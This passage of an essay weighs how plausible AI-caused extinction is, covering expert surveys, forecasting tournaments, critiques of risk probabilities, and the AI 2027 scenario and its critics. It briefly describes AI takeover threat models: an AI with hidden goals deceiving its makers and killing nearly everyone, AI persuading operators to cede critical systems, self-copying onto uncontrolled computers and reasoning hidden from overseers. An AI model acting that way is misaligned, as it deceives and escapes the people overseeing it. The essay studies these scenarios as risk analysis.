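The expected gain is a little under 4 centuries. The broad hypothesis that the risk will fall at least tenfold has a credence of 11 percent. Multiplying that by 10,000 centuries, a figure that belongs only to the last row, gives 1,100 centuries, which is almost 300 times too much. This mistake may explain part of the dispute. A credence of 1 percent or more sounds reasonable for "risk is high now and will be much lower later", but Thorstad doubts the version in which risk falls by four or five orders of magnitude and there are a billion safe years. Both views could be right, as long as nobody combines the probability of the broad version with the stakes of the detailed one.

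Splitting a row into smaller ones doesn't change the total for someone who adds up the expected values of every row, but it can change the total for someone who ignores rows below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 1 percent, they would ignore the last two rows, which make up half of the expected gain.

A cut-off therefore needs a rule for how finely to divide scenarios, and neither philosopher offers one. A sensible rule would group scenarios that the same measure would prevent. If the same monitoring would stop one AI system from taking over a power grid and another from copying itself onto computers that nobody controls, a government deciding whether to pay for that monitoring should add the two probabilities. If the two scenarios need separate measures, each measure has to be worth its cost for the risk it addresses.

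Describing the same views differently can also change who sounds overconfident. A commenter on Chappell's first post, tobycrisford, imagined one person who gives the time of perils a 10 percent chance and another who gives it 10⁻²⁰. The second sounds wildly overconfident. But if both are asked for the risk of extinction in the 50th century, assuming humanity gets that far, the second can say 1 in 1,000, while the first seems to need a vanishingly small number. The commenter later withdrew the example after noticing that the expected length of the future is infinite even if the risk falls only as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of the century. The risk in the 50th century would then be 1 in 50, which is not an extreme claim.

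The withdrawal may have gone too far. The expected length does grow without limit, but very slowly. If humanity reached the 50th century under this rule, it could expect to survive only about 600 of the roughly ten million centuries in the next billion years. A future closer to those that longtermists describe would require the risk to fall faster or the population to grow a great deal.

### When two people start from different priors

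Thorstad's demand for evidence assumes that there is a neutral starting point, which each new claim has to move people away from. Suppose one person starts with a credence of 1 percent in a hypothesis and another starts with one in 10 billion. Both then see evidence that is 100 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the first person's credence rises to about 50 percent and the second's to one in 100 million. Evidence that is plenty for the first person is almost worthless to the second, so "enough evidence" has no fixed meaning between them. They can still try to agree on how strongly the evidence favors the hypothesis, and on why their starting credences differ so much.

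Chappell is therefore right that neither side's priors should be accepted by default. But that doesn't mean all priors are equally good, or that stating a number gives a reason for it. As in Price's dispute with *Nature*, how much each side has to show depends on what it wants others to do. Calling the argument for a risk inconclusive isn't enough to show that the risk isn't worth discussing, and a probability of at least 1 percent is only a small part of the case for an expensive measure.

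In the discussion under Chappell's January post, Mathers gave an example of how to justify a small probability. He supposed a 25 percent chance of artificial general intelligence within 100 years, because it is possible in principle, technology can change a great deal in a few decades, and companies are spending enormous sums on it. Spread evenly, this gives 2.5 percent per decade. He divided the figure for the next decade by five, in case the early decades are less likely, and got 0.5 percent, which he still thought worth worrying about. He admitted that 25 percent might be much too high. Fergusq could reject the 25 percent estimate, but would then have to say which of those grounds was wrong, or how much lower the estimate should be.

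## Expert surveys: does a median of 5 percent make extinction plausible?

Mathers built his 0.5 percent from premises that fergusq could dispute one at a time. The most quoted figures on AI risk instead come from surveys, in which researchers usually state only a probability. The best known is a median of 5 percent for human extinction or something similarly bad. It is five times Chappell's 1 percent and comes from thousands of people who work on AI, so many readers take it to settle that extinction is at least plausible. Whether it does depends on how the researchers understood the question and what people mean when they give a small number.

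### How researchers came to say 5 percent

The figure comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023, her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team described the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

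*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey by AI Impacts in which almost every participant answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. Half gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. A quarter answered the same question about the next 100 years, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent. The remaining quarter gave the probability that humanity's inability to control advanced AI systems would cause such an outcome, with a median of 10 percent and a mean of 19.4 percent.

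These results are odd because the third question is narrower than the first but got higher estimates. If people's failure to control AI causes a catastrophe, then AI advances have caused it, so the narrower outcome can't be more probable. Different people answered each question, so no respondent contradicted themselves. The medians may also exaggerate the difference, because people tend to give round numbers. When about half a group answers 10 percent or more, a few answers decide whether the median is 5 or 10. But the means differ by 3 points, and with samples of this size, chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in 100 surveys. Naming a cause seems to have raised the estimates. A known mechanism is a good reason to call a scenario plausible, but not to give it a higher probability than the broader risk that includes it.

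Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, left out the "disempowerment" half of the survey question. Nobody knows how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction. AI Impacts suspects the share is low, partly because some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind.

A median is only the middle answer, so it doesn't show that researchers agree, which the headline also suggests. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against a different misreading of the 2022 survey, that 5 percent of researchers expect disaster. Nearly half of the respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart give that share as between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

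AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding replies from people it had invited by mistake. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the extinction figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median answer to the general question was 10 percent, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts pooled the three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

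A small shift in the answers doubled the median by moving it from one round number to the next. The mean rose by only about two points, and on some wordings the share of people at 10 percent or above had already been close to half. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and Portfolio adds that they probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less at these venues than they used to.

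A researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something else. In the same survey, 83 percent found it substantially or extremely concerning that AI makes false information easier to spread, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. The first study asked researchers for a credence, while the second asked for their main concern, which may depend on how soon a harm will arrive and whether anyone can do something about it.

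### Who answered

About 85 percent of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 did not take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might be biased towards alarm, and people who fear AI might indeed be keener to answer questions about its future.

AI Impacts has a fairly good reply. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit when extinction came up. Only 10.3 percent said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The most useful check is the median among respondents who had given the subject little thought and had at most discussed it a few times. It was still 5 percent, so campaigners did not produce the result.

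The same check weakens the survey in another way. If people who have barely thought about a question give the same answer as everyone else, their expertise probably has little to do with the answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Being able to train a language model doesn't make a researcher an expert on whether humanity will keep control of a much more capable one. Still, the 5 percent is not simply a product of inattention, because respondents to the AI Impacts survey who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities.

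Different groups can give very different answers to nearly the same question. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience's median answer was in the range of 40 to 60 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people chose to attend. The audience also picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered a slightly different question more than two years later.

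### Forecasters who argued for months

Careful discussion might bring the estimates closer together. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade one another, and those who succeeded earned money.

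The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Few participants changed their minds. Estimates also varied within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and a quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less.

The Institute then ran a study that paired forecasters who were worried about AI with sceptical ones, and they too remained far apart after long discussion. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Institute traced many of their disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. Bayes' rule predicts this result for people who start from very different priors and share little decisive evidence. Surveying a few thousand more researchers therefore won't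 resolve the disagreement, though it would measure it more precisely.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a different outcome, a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate answers for slow and rapid progress. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figure is 10 percent. Someone who accepted both figures, and thought the two scenarios equally likely with nothing in between, would put the overall chance at 6 percent. So part of the disagreement about catastrophe may be about how fast AI will improve, and events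 can settle that question long before 2100.

A "catastrophe" can be far less severe than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of 272 experts in late 2025, who judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. It gives more than a million deaths, or losses of more than $100 billion, as examples of such an outcome. A severe cyberattack could cost that much without killing anyone. The 10 percent from this study therefore doesn't support the 10 percent from AI Impacts in a debate about extinction.

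| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through failure to control AI | 10% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
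| Expert panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100, after slow progress | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, after rapid progress | 10% |

### "I can't exclude it"

A respondent who thinks extinction is barely possible still has to give a number. If zero sounds arrogant, 1 percent or 5 percent may be the smallest number that comes to mind. The respondent would then be applying regularity, and the survey would show only that few researchers are certain humanity will survive.

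AI Impacts discusses evidence for this from the Forecasting Research Institute. Members of the public first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given in the usual format. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn an answer of 5 percent into 1 in 20 million. If we count only people now alive, a 5 percent risk justifies both the $10 million study and the $100 billion restriction from the earlier examples, while a risk of 1 in 20 million justifies neither.

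It isn't clear which format better captures what people believe. A percentage box suggests whole numbers between 0 and 100. But the "1 in X" format makes it easy to add zeros, and an example with 300,000 in it suggests a large X. Perhaps many people have no settled credence in extinction.

Grace doubts that the effect explains the survey of researchers. As far as she knows, the Institute has observed it only once. Someone who put the chance at one in a million and felt they had to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. She accepts that many of the answers of 0 and 1 percent may stand for much smaller probabilities.

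Politeness about saying zero may explain many of the small answers in the 2024 survey, but it can't explain the results as a whole. As a rough test, suppose that everyone who answered below 10 percent meant zero. They made up 49 percent of respondents, so changing their answers to zero would lower the mean of 18.2 percent by at most 4.9 points, leaving it above 13 percent. Just over half of respondents answered 10 percent or more. Even if everyone who answered below 25 percent had meant zero, the mean would be at least 6.5 percent.

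A 10 percent answer can be vague too. In September 2026, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton agreed in a BBC interview that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying in the same interview, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Hinton has mechanisms in mind, including engineered viruses and cyberattacks, but he didn't derive the 10 percent from them. Others clearly mean the number as a warning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and considers that absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

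Some people would rather not give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI causes extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said that too little is known to make an estimate. A median can't include that last answer. Almost all of AI Impacts' respondents gave a number when asked, but some of them may also have thought that too little is known to make an estimate.

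### Surveys and debates that use the word itself

Asking about plausibility directly doesn't remove the ambiguity. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4 percent found this very plausible, 33.3 percent somewhat plausible and 7.8 percent not plausible at all. The question asks about the plausibility of a risk, and something can pose a risk without being likely to do harm. A respondent who put the chance of disaster at 1 percent could answer "very plausible", meaning that the estimate was well founded, while another with the same estimate could answer "not plausible at all".

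The Munk Debate of June 2023, a public debate in Toronto, had the same problem. Its motion was that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". This could mean that there is some chance of AI destroying humanity, in which case opponents would have to prove that the chance is zero. It could also mean that AI is on course to destroy humanity unless something changes, and then supporters would have to show that disaster is likely. A listener who put the chance at 5 percent could vote for the motion on the first reading and against it on the second. We therefore can't tell from the votes in such a debate what the audience believes about the risk, and a swing in the vote may mean only that the speakers changed how people read "poses".

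A reader raised this with AI Impacts, which had published a list of arguments for existential risk from AI and asked people what they thought of them. The reader complained that the list did not distinguish between "existential risk is possible" and "is likely". The reader had judged the arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe was likely, and had often rejected them. But the argument from expert opinion cited a 5 percent risk, so it obviously wasn't meant to show that catastrophe was likely. The reader thought the difference hugely important, because a credible but unlikely threat calls for hard work, whereas a near certainty calls for drastic measures soon.

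The complaint is fair, but an argument can be good even if it only raises the probability from 1 percent to 3 percent.

### Are the numbers fit for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. They write that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic.

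One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. For AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that no event has a perfect reference class, and that AI differs from other cases only in degree.

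Another way is to calculate from a theory that both sides accept. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. LA-602 also calculated from accepted physics. For AI, some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power a human-level system would need by guessing how much the brain uses, but even a correct estimate would not show how likely people are to lose control of such a system.

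That leaves judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions, such as elections, is little evidence of good judgment about AI, and that it can't show whether the forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would get the better score, one would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

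Those enormous numbers come largely from the set-up, because only one event in 100 is rare enough for the two forecasters to differ. A test that used only rare events would be much quicker. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters, whose true probabilities are one in a million, and none of them happens. If 1 percent had been right each time, the chance of no disasters would have been 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the record would suggest exaggeration. We can therefore detect a habit of overestimating rare dangers. But their other objection still holds, since someone who is well calibrated about floods and bank failures may still be badly wrong about superintelligence.

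They also give reasons to expect that the estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they think AI can change the world, which also gives them reason to fear that it could change the world for the worse. Forecasting also attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens incurs an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does better to answer near the top of their range. These suspicions are reasonable, but other pressures push estimates down. For example, researchers who build AI for a living have a motive to think their work is safe.

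Their political argument doesn't depend on the direction of the bias. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and in a liberal democracy that explanation shouldn't rest on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. "The median expert said 5 percent" is a poor explanation if the expert can't say how they arrived at that number.

AI Impacts replies that there is no alternative to guessing, because a government that speeds up a technology relies on a guess about its harms just as much as one that regulates it. When no good model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

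The break-even formula partly supports the reply. A government that refuses to fund the $10 million study because nobody knows the probability of extinction is acting as if that probability were below 1 in 8 million, the study's break-even point. The lack of a reference class is no reason to think the probability is that low. The surveys are less help in deciding on a costly restriction, because none of them estimates how much of the risk the restriction would remove.

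Taken at face value, the two groups' estimates also support more similar policies than one might expect. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent, or about 1 in 260, is 30 times the probability at which the $100 billion restriction breaks even, so both their estimate and the AI experts' 3 percent justify it. If a measure would remove a tenth of the risk, the eightfold gap between the estimates affects whether it is worth its cost only when that cost is between about $3 trillion and $24 trillion. For anything cheaper, the important question is whether both estimates could be too high by a factor of 100 or a million. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this doubt, and a closer study of the medians won't resolve it.

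In practice, the two sides are fairly close. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting as research or say that governments should ignore the risk. AI Impacts calls its figures rough estimates and says that they are often a better reason for urgent further analysis than for acting on the exact numbers. On either view, the surveys can count towards a threshold for discussion, but an expensive measure would need other support.

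### What two identical answers can hide

The surveys refute the claim, once common, that nobody who works in AI takes existential risk seriously. If that claim had been true, it would have been evidence that the risk was small, so learning that it is false should raise an outsider's estimate of the risk somewhat. How much depends on how differently researchers would have answered if the risk were negligible. If most of them would have written 5 percent anyway, because it sounds modest or because their colleagues say it, then the survey is weak evidence. The 2,778 researchers also read the same papers and the same news, so their answers are not 2,778 independent pieces of evidence.

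To judge whether a scenario is plausible, a reader needs the reasons behind the estimate. The participants in the persuasion tournament wrote theirs down. Some thought that an AI might take over critical systems by talking their operators into it. Others imagined that it might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipe out humanity by accident. Some were less worried because an AI might look for resources in space and leave the earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as speculation that anyone could engage in, and they may be right. But a reader can still examine each scenario, for instance by asking how much the cold helps a computer and whether an AI would have an easier way to cool its computers.

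A percentage alone doesn't show which scenario a respondent had in mind. Two researchers who both answer 5 percent may be thinking of different things, one of an engineered virus and the other of a slow loss of political control to machines. If someone invented a reliable defence against engineered viruses, the first researcher should lower their estimate a great deal and the second hardly at all, but a reader who had only the two numbers couldn't tell which one to lower.

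## AI 2027: how a detailed story relates to its probability

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a dated story of how AI might overtake humanity within a few years but, unlike a survey answer, gives no probability for the story as a whole. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland has an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

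The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By the end of the year it has trained Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research, and by early 2026 the company is improving its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. China's government pools the country's best researchers and plans to steal OpenBrain's models. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of research, and Agent-3 follows within months. By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and about 50 times as fast.

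Agent-4 has goals of its own, and its makers find signs that it is working against them. The story then has two endings. In "slowdown", the makers switch to systems they can understand better, and humanity survives. In "race", they continue, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. By 2035 the only humanlike creatures left are bioengineered ones that sit in offices and approve of everything the AI does.

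### What kind of claim is it?

*AI 2027* calls its story a "best guess" and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. It also calls the story "one of many possible futures" and describes the task as impossible, comparing it to predicting the course of a third world war. A note added in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings says that, at publication, 2027 was its authors' most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their median dates were somewhat later. These statements are compatible, because someone can give 2027 a 15 percent chance, give every later year less, and still expect AGI to arrive after 2030.

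In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. He accepted that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thought a specific hypothesis was worth working out even if it is unlikely.

A best guess can be very unlikely. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. Heads is the best guess for each toss, so the most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, but its probability is less than 3 percent (0.7¹⁰). That sequence also overstates how many heads to expect, since the most likely number is seven. A story in which each step is the most likely sequel to the one before can have the same problems. The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, although they then scrapped that draft and started again.

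### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, published in May 2025, calls the story a work of fiction that many readers mistook for science. He thinks it consists of one long shot after another, and that the whole scenario fails if any single step does. To show how fast the probability shrinks, he supposes that the dark ending needs eight independent conditions and gives each a 1 in 20 chance, which he considers generous. The result is

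0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

or about 4 in 100 billion. Marcus concludes that the chance of this ending within a decade is indistinguishable from zero, and that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

The multiplication is correct, but the conditions aren't independent. An AI that greatly speeds up AI research makes an even better AI more likely. Suppose the first condition has a 1 in 20 chance, and each of the other seven has an even chance once the earlier ones hold. The probability that all eight hold is then about 1 in 2,600, ten million times his figure.

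The figure also applies only to one ending by one date. Marcus says that a late step would delay the rest of the timeline, and he can't promise that AGI won't arrive within ten years. If an AI wiped out humanity in 2045 and didn't breed office workers to replace it, the story would be false even though AI had caused human extinction. As with Thorstad's billion safe years, a tiny probability for the detailed version is little evidence about the probability of the broad one.

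Marcus's better objection is that AI 2027 gives no causal mechanism for its later steps. In the story, Agent-2 gets smarter every day by learning from synthetic data, meaning examples generated by AI systems. Marcus accepts that this has worked well for mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. But nobody knows how to check synthetic data about, say, a drone war between India and Pakistan. Agent-3 depends on a breakthrough in "neuralese", a way for a model to reason without putting its thoughts into words. Marcus complains that at such points the story turns to politics, and readers learn what the President heard in a briefing instead of how anyone built the system.

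This objection is to the story's plausibility, and it would matter even if all the dates were removed. It is only partly fair, because AI 2027 comes with separate research on timelines, on the speed of AI-driven progress and on the goals that AI systems might have. Marcus praises the appendix about superhuman coding, but points out that only one of its three forecasts put the chance of superhuman coding by 2027 as high as 50 percent, and that the dark ending requires much more than good coding.

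### A curve that reaches infinity

The coding forecast soon drew a more technical attack. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models*. One of the models extrapolates the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In its faster version, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the doubling before. If the first takes d months, then infinitely many doublings take

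d + 0.9d + 0.9²d + ... = 10d

If the first doubling takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at one hour or one second. titotal objected that the authors had little evidence for this curve and that it made their forecast depend far too little on how capable AI systems already were.

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to correct some mistakes and paid titotal $500 for pointing them out, but they defended the accelerating curve. They argued that an AI that can complete a one-month project may need few new skills to complete a two-month one, and that an AI better than people at everything would have no limit on the length of the projects it could complete. They also maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. That may well have been true, but it is a weaker claim than a forecast, and one can accept it without trusting the forecasting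 model.

### What early success can show

The authors later estimated that AI progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, then revised this to "more like 75%". In the scenario, Agent-4 arrives 29 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace this would take about 45 months, until the end of 2028, and at 75 percent about 39 months, until mid-2028. Marcus was right that events would lag behind the scenario, but he had also expected systems like Agent-1 to remain error-prone demonstrations for years, and three quarters of the scenario's pace is much faster than that. The authors were assessing their own forecast, and one ratio for 2025 can't show how fast the later steps will go.

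The early steps also involve a different kind of prediction from the later ones. Up to the end of 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and it describes this part as substantially more grounded than the rest. After that, in the scenario, AI systems speed up their own development, acquire goals nobody intended and hide them, and a few powerful people decide whether to continue. Accurate predictions about computing power are evidence for these later steps only to the extent that the steps depend on computing power.

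Bayes' rule shows how much support passes from one to the other. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Hypothesis | Credence before 2025 | Probability of fast progress in 2025 if true | Credence after fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stays fast and people lose control | 10% | 80% | 16% |
| Progress stays fast and people keep control | 40% | 80% | 64% |
| Progress soon stalls | 50% | 20% | 20% |

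The credence in loss of control rises from 10 to 16 percent because a stall, the main thing that would have prevented it, now looks less likely. Keeping control is still four times as likely as losing it, because fast progress was equally likely under both hypotheses. To change that ratio, people need evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, such as findings on whether capable AI systems deceive the people who supervise them.

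### The forecasters and Poland

Adding detail to a story can only lower its probability, but often makes it more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the second answer. That answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

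Marcus mentions Linda in connection with *AI 2027*, but another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is a closer parallel. In July 1982 they tested 115 people at an international congress on forecasting, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations. Adding the invasion more than tripled the average estimate (a geometric mean), from 0.14 percent for the suspension alone to 0.47 percent for both events together.

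The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others have defended the students. In everyday English, "probable" can mean something like "plausible", and the feminist bank teller does fit Linda's description better. When researchers ask instead how many of 100 such women are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer people make the mistake. This defence applies less well to the forecasters, because they gave numerical probabilities. But each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent. The same was true in the AI Impacts survey, where naming a cause of extinction also raised the estimates.

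This probably happened because an invasion of Poland gave some forecasters a reason for the break in relations, while those who read only about the break had to think of a reason themselves. The second group's low estimate may have been the mistaken one. If the story about Poland reminded a forecaster of a real danger, the right response was to raise the probability of a break *from any cause* and keep the probability of the full story below it. Similarly, *AI 2027* may give readers good grounds for raising their credence in loss of control, provided they give the story itself a lower credence than they give loss of control.

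### From "can" to "will"

The wording of a claim can have a similar effect. In *Can > Will* (2013), Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková found that speakers tend to use "can" for the most extreme outcome available. For example, if a few batteries in a test run much longer than the rest, people will say that the battery "can" last that long. Listeners, however, tend to think that an outcome described this way is fairly probable.

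Kokotajlo and colleagues write that it is "strikingly plausible that superintelligence could arrive" by the end of the decade. "Strikingly" strengthens the claim but "could" weakens it, so a cautious reader may think there is good reason not to rule out superintelligence by then, while a worried reader may think it will probably arrive.

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described how such a possibility comes to be treated as fact. He criticised writers on the ethics of nanotechnology who began with an "if", such as a device that might one day enhance the human brain, and went on to a "then", such as the urgent need to deal with its effects on society, as though the device were no longer hypothetical. Nordmann thought that this wasted scarce ethical concern on incredible futures and drew it away from present problems. *Nature*'s editors later made a similar complaint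 about AI.

The note that Kokotajlo and his co-authors added in November 2025 suggests that something like this happened to their story, since readers had evidently taken the year in the title as a firm prediction. Still, Nordmann's complaint doesn't show that examining a remote "if" is wrong. The physicists at Berkeley did so in 1942 and then checked whether the condition could be met. The mistake is to prepare for the consequence while forgetting that the condition is still in doubt.

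### Stories that don't need a probability

Companies and armed forces have long used scenarios without asking how probable they are. Before the 1973 oil crisis, planners at Royal Dutch Shell had worked through what a sharp rise in the oil price would mean for the company. Scenario planners usually write several scenarios and look for a plan that would work tolerably well in all of them. Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin's *Plausibility and Probability in Scenario Planning* (2014) associates plausibility and probability with different ways of working. In the approach based on plausibility, a scenario is useful if it makes readers question what they take for granted, whether or not it comes true.

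James Derbyshire (2017) found a theoretical basis for this approach in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Shackle proposed that people facing an uncertain future should ask how surprised they would be if something happened. Zero potential surprise means they see no obstacle to it. These judgments don't have to add up to a fixed total, so ten rival futures can all have zero potential surprise, whereas their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

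Shackle also had a different rule for sequences of events. A sequence is only as surprising as its most surprising step, given the steps before it, so twenty unsurprising steps make an unsurprising story. But if each of those steps has a probability of 90 percent given the ones before, the probability of the whole story is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. This may be why a reader can finish *AI 2027* without finding anything absurd and still be right to think it almost certainly won't happen.

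*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, also separates plausibility from probability. Lohn imagines that someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3.

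Lohn suggests asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and against it separately. Two experts who both put the probability of catastrophe at 25 percent may give very different ratings. One may be 25 percent certain of catastrophe and 75 percent certain that there won't be one. The other may have almost no evidence either way, with 0.1 percent certainty for catastrophe, 0.3 percent against it and 99.6 percent ignorance. For the second expert, the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7 percent.

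Lohn's technical term "Plausibility" is far from specific support, as this number illustrates. It measures how little evidence there is *against* a claim, so a scenario that nobody has examined would score close to 100 percent. It is therefore a graded form of "possible", and almost everything would pass a threshold based on it. His Belief is closer to what makes a scenario plausible in the usual sense, and asking for both measures would be better than asking for one percentage.

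The planners' defence covers part of what *AI 2027* set out to do. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people acted out how governments and companies might respond, and it compares the project to US military war games about Taiwan. An improbable story can still serve this kind of planning. A government might learn from it that nobody has the authority to shut down a dangerous system, and fixing that would cost little and be useful in many other futures. But *AI 2027* also aimed at predictive accuracy, and people who want to justify a $100 billion restriction have to know roughly how likely the danger is.

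### Carlsmith's six premises

One way to estimate a probability is to reduce many possible stories to the few conditions they share. Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. He set out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

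| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
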